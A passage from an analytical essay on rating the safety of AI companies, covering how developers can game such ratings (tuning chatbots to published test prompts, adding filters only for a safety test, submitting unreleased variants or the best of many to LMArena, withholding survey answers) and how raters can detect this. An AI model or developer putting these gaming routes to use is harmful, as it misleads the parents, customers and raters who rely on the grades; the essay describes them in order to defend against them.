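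A rater can detect whether a provider has tuned a chatbot to published test prompts by keeping other prompts private and comparing the results. If the chatbot mishandles 1% of 500 published prompts and 6% of 500 private ones, the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. The private prompts might be harder, so the rater should check whether other chatbots show a similar gap. MLCommons keeps its official prompts private. But a provider can often see the prompts sent to its own servers, so private prompts become less useful over time. The rater should use accounts that don't identify it and replace some of the prompts in every edition.

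Once rating criteria are public, companies can easily write policies that earn credit but exist only on paper. The Future of Life Institute gave four developers without a safety framework some credit for signing general safety commitments, which one reviewer dismissed as "generic and used only as a reference".

Rotating the indicators makes it less rewarding for companies to fix only what was last measured. Suppose a scheme has 40 governance indicators and picks ten at random for each edition. On average, only 2.5 of last year's ten would appear again this year. To be confident of a good grade, a company would have to work on all 40, which is what the rater wants. The scheme should keep a few of the most important indicators in every edition so that readers can compare years.

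Raters can use spot checks to catch false or exaggerated answers. If a company exaggerates eight of its 40 survey answers and the rater checks five at random, the chance of catching at least one is about 69%. With ten checks it is 92%. Visits to check answers should also come at short notice. An Australian expert told Fenney and colleagues that hospital inspectors there sometimes give about a week's warning instead of six months. The expert thought this was fairly effective at making good practice routine, and that it meant less work for hospitals because inspectors ask for fewer documents.

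Ratings that rely on self-reported data can go badly wrong, as American nursing homes show. Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older people, has given homes one to five stars since 2008. The stars depend partly on inspectors' findings, but homes originally reported their own staffing levels and still report much of the data on residents' health.

Sanghavi, Pan and Caudry (2020) compared nursing homes' reports with hospital bills for about 150,000 falls that caused major injuries. The homes had reported only 57.5% of them. Some of the omissions may have been clerical errors, but a home that failed to report falls looked safer whatever the reason.

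Medicare had more success with staffing once it began to use payroll records, which are harder to fake than survey answers. In 2018 it cut the staffing ratings of almost 1,400 nursing homes, about one in eleven, because they either had too few registered nurses or failed to supply records proving they had enough.

AI raters rarely have an independent record like hospital bills to check a company's figures against, but they can create a small one. For example, testers posing as parents could send the teenagers' chatbot company ten serious complaints during the year. If the company reported only six complaints in total, raters would know its count was too low. Raters can also check the company's figures against lawsuits and news reports.

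A developer can game a rating by submitting a version of its product that few customers will use. In April 2025, Meta entered an experimental version of its Llama 4 model in LMArena, a leaderboard where users vote for the better of two answers. Meta had tuned this version for conversation, and it wasn't the model that people could download. LMArena measures popularity rather than safety, but a developer could do the same in a safety test by adding strict filters only for the test. FLI used the leaderboard, now called Arena, to help choose which companies to grade.

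Companies can also test many versions and publish only the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on LMArena before the Llama 4 release. Even if 27 versions are equally good, and their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the best will score about two points above the average. Announcing every assessment at the start prevents this too, provided the rater publishes every result. The rater should also test the service through accounts that anyone could open.

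Companies can benefit from withholding information when buyers see a grade but don't notice how much information is missing behind it. In theory, buyers would assume the worst about every silent company, which would lead to what economists call *unravelling*. The safest silent company would disclose its information to prove buyers wrong, the next safest would then have the same reason to disclose, and so on until only the worst was silent.

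FLI's penalty for ignoring its survey is small. With equal weights, answering adds at most 0.07 points to a company's overall score, the same as endorsing the superintelligence statement. Suppose reviewers would give a company a C for governance on public evidence, but honest survey answers would lower the grade to an F. The lower grade would take 0.33 points off the overall score, more than answering could add, so the company would score higher by not answering.

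A rater could penalise silence more heavily by extending the cap for unanswered governance questions to every key question. Companies with legitimate secrets could answer through an independent auditor. The rater should also treat a company that promptly reports an incident and fixes the cause better than one whose incident a journalist discovers.

### Whether grades make weak companies respectable

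Some critics think that rating AI companies does harm even if nobody games the rating. A company that comes first can tell customers it is the safest in the industry, though its grade may only mean that the others are worse. One of FLI's reviewers described companies "pushing their product as safer than alternatives" when the differences are marginal for the largest risks, and called this safety-washing. Wang and colleagues make a similar point about voluntary pledges, which can make a company seem to have taken significant action when it hasn't changed anything.

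The objection applies even to the raters' most severe verdicts. A parent who reads that a chatbot "requires improvement" may assume that somebody has inspected it and would have banned it if it were dangerous. People are used to grades for restaurants and care homes, where a regulator can close the worst, but nobody behind the main AI ratings has that power.

Raters can reply that companies will call themselves safe whether or not anyone grades them. Without ratings, customers would have only the companies' own descriptions to go on. FLI's grades have also been unflattering. It has never given any company an overall grade above a C+, and in 2026 it failed three of the nine it graded.

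I think the reply works for a company that gets an F but is much weaker for the company ranked first. Raters can reduce the problem by leaving out ranks and stating what the best-rated company still fails to do. They can also let companies quote a grade in advertising only if the full scale, the date and the reason for any cap on the grade appear beside it. If a company breaks this rule, the raters can correct it publicly.

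A rater could fairly easily test whether the critics are right about parents. It could show one group a description of a chatbot, show another group the same description with the grade "requires improvement", and ask both whether they would let a 13-year-old use it. If the second group is more willing, the label is reassuring parents when it should warn them, and the rater should change it before publishing another grade.
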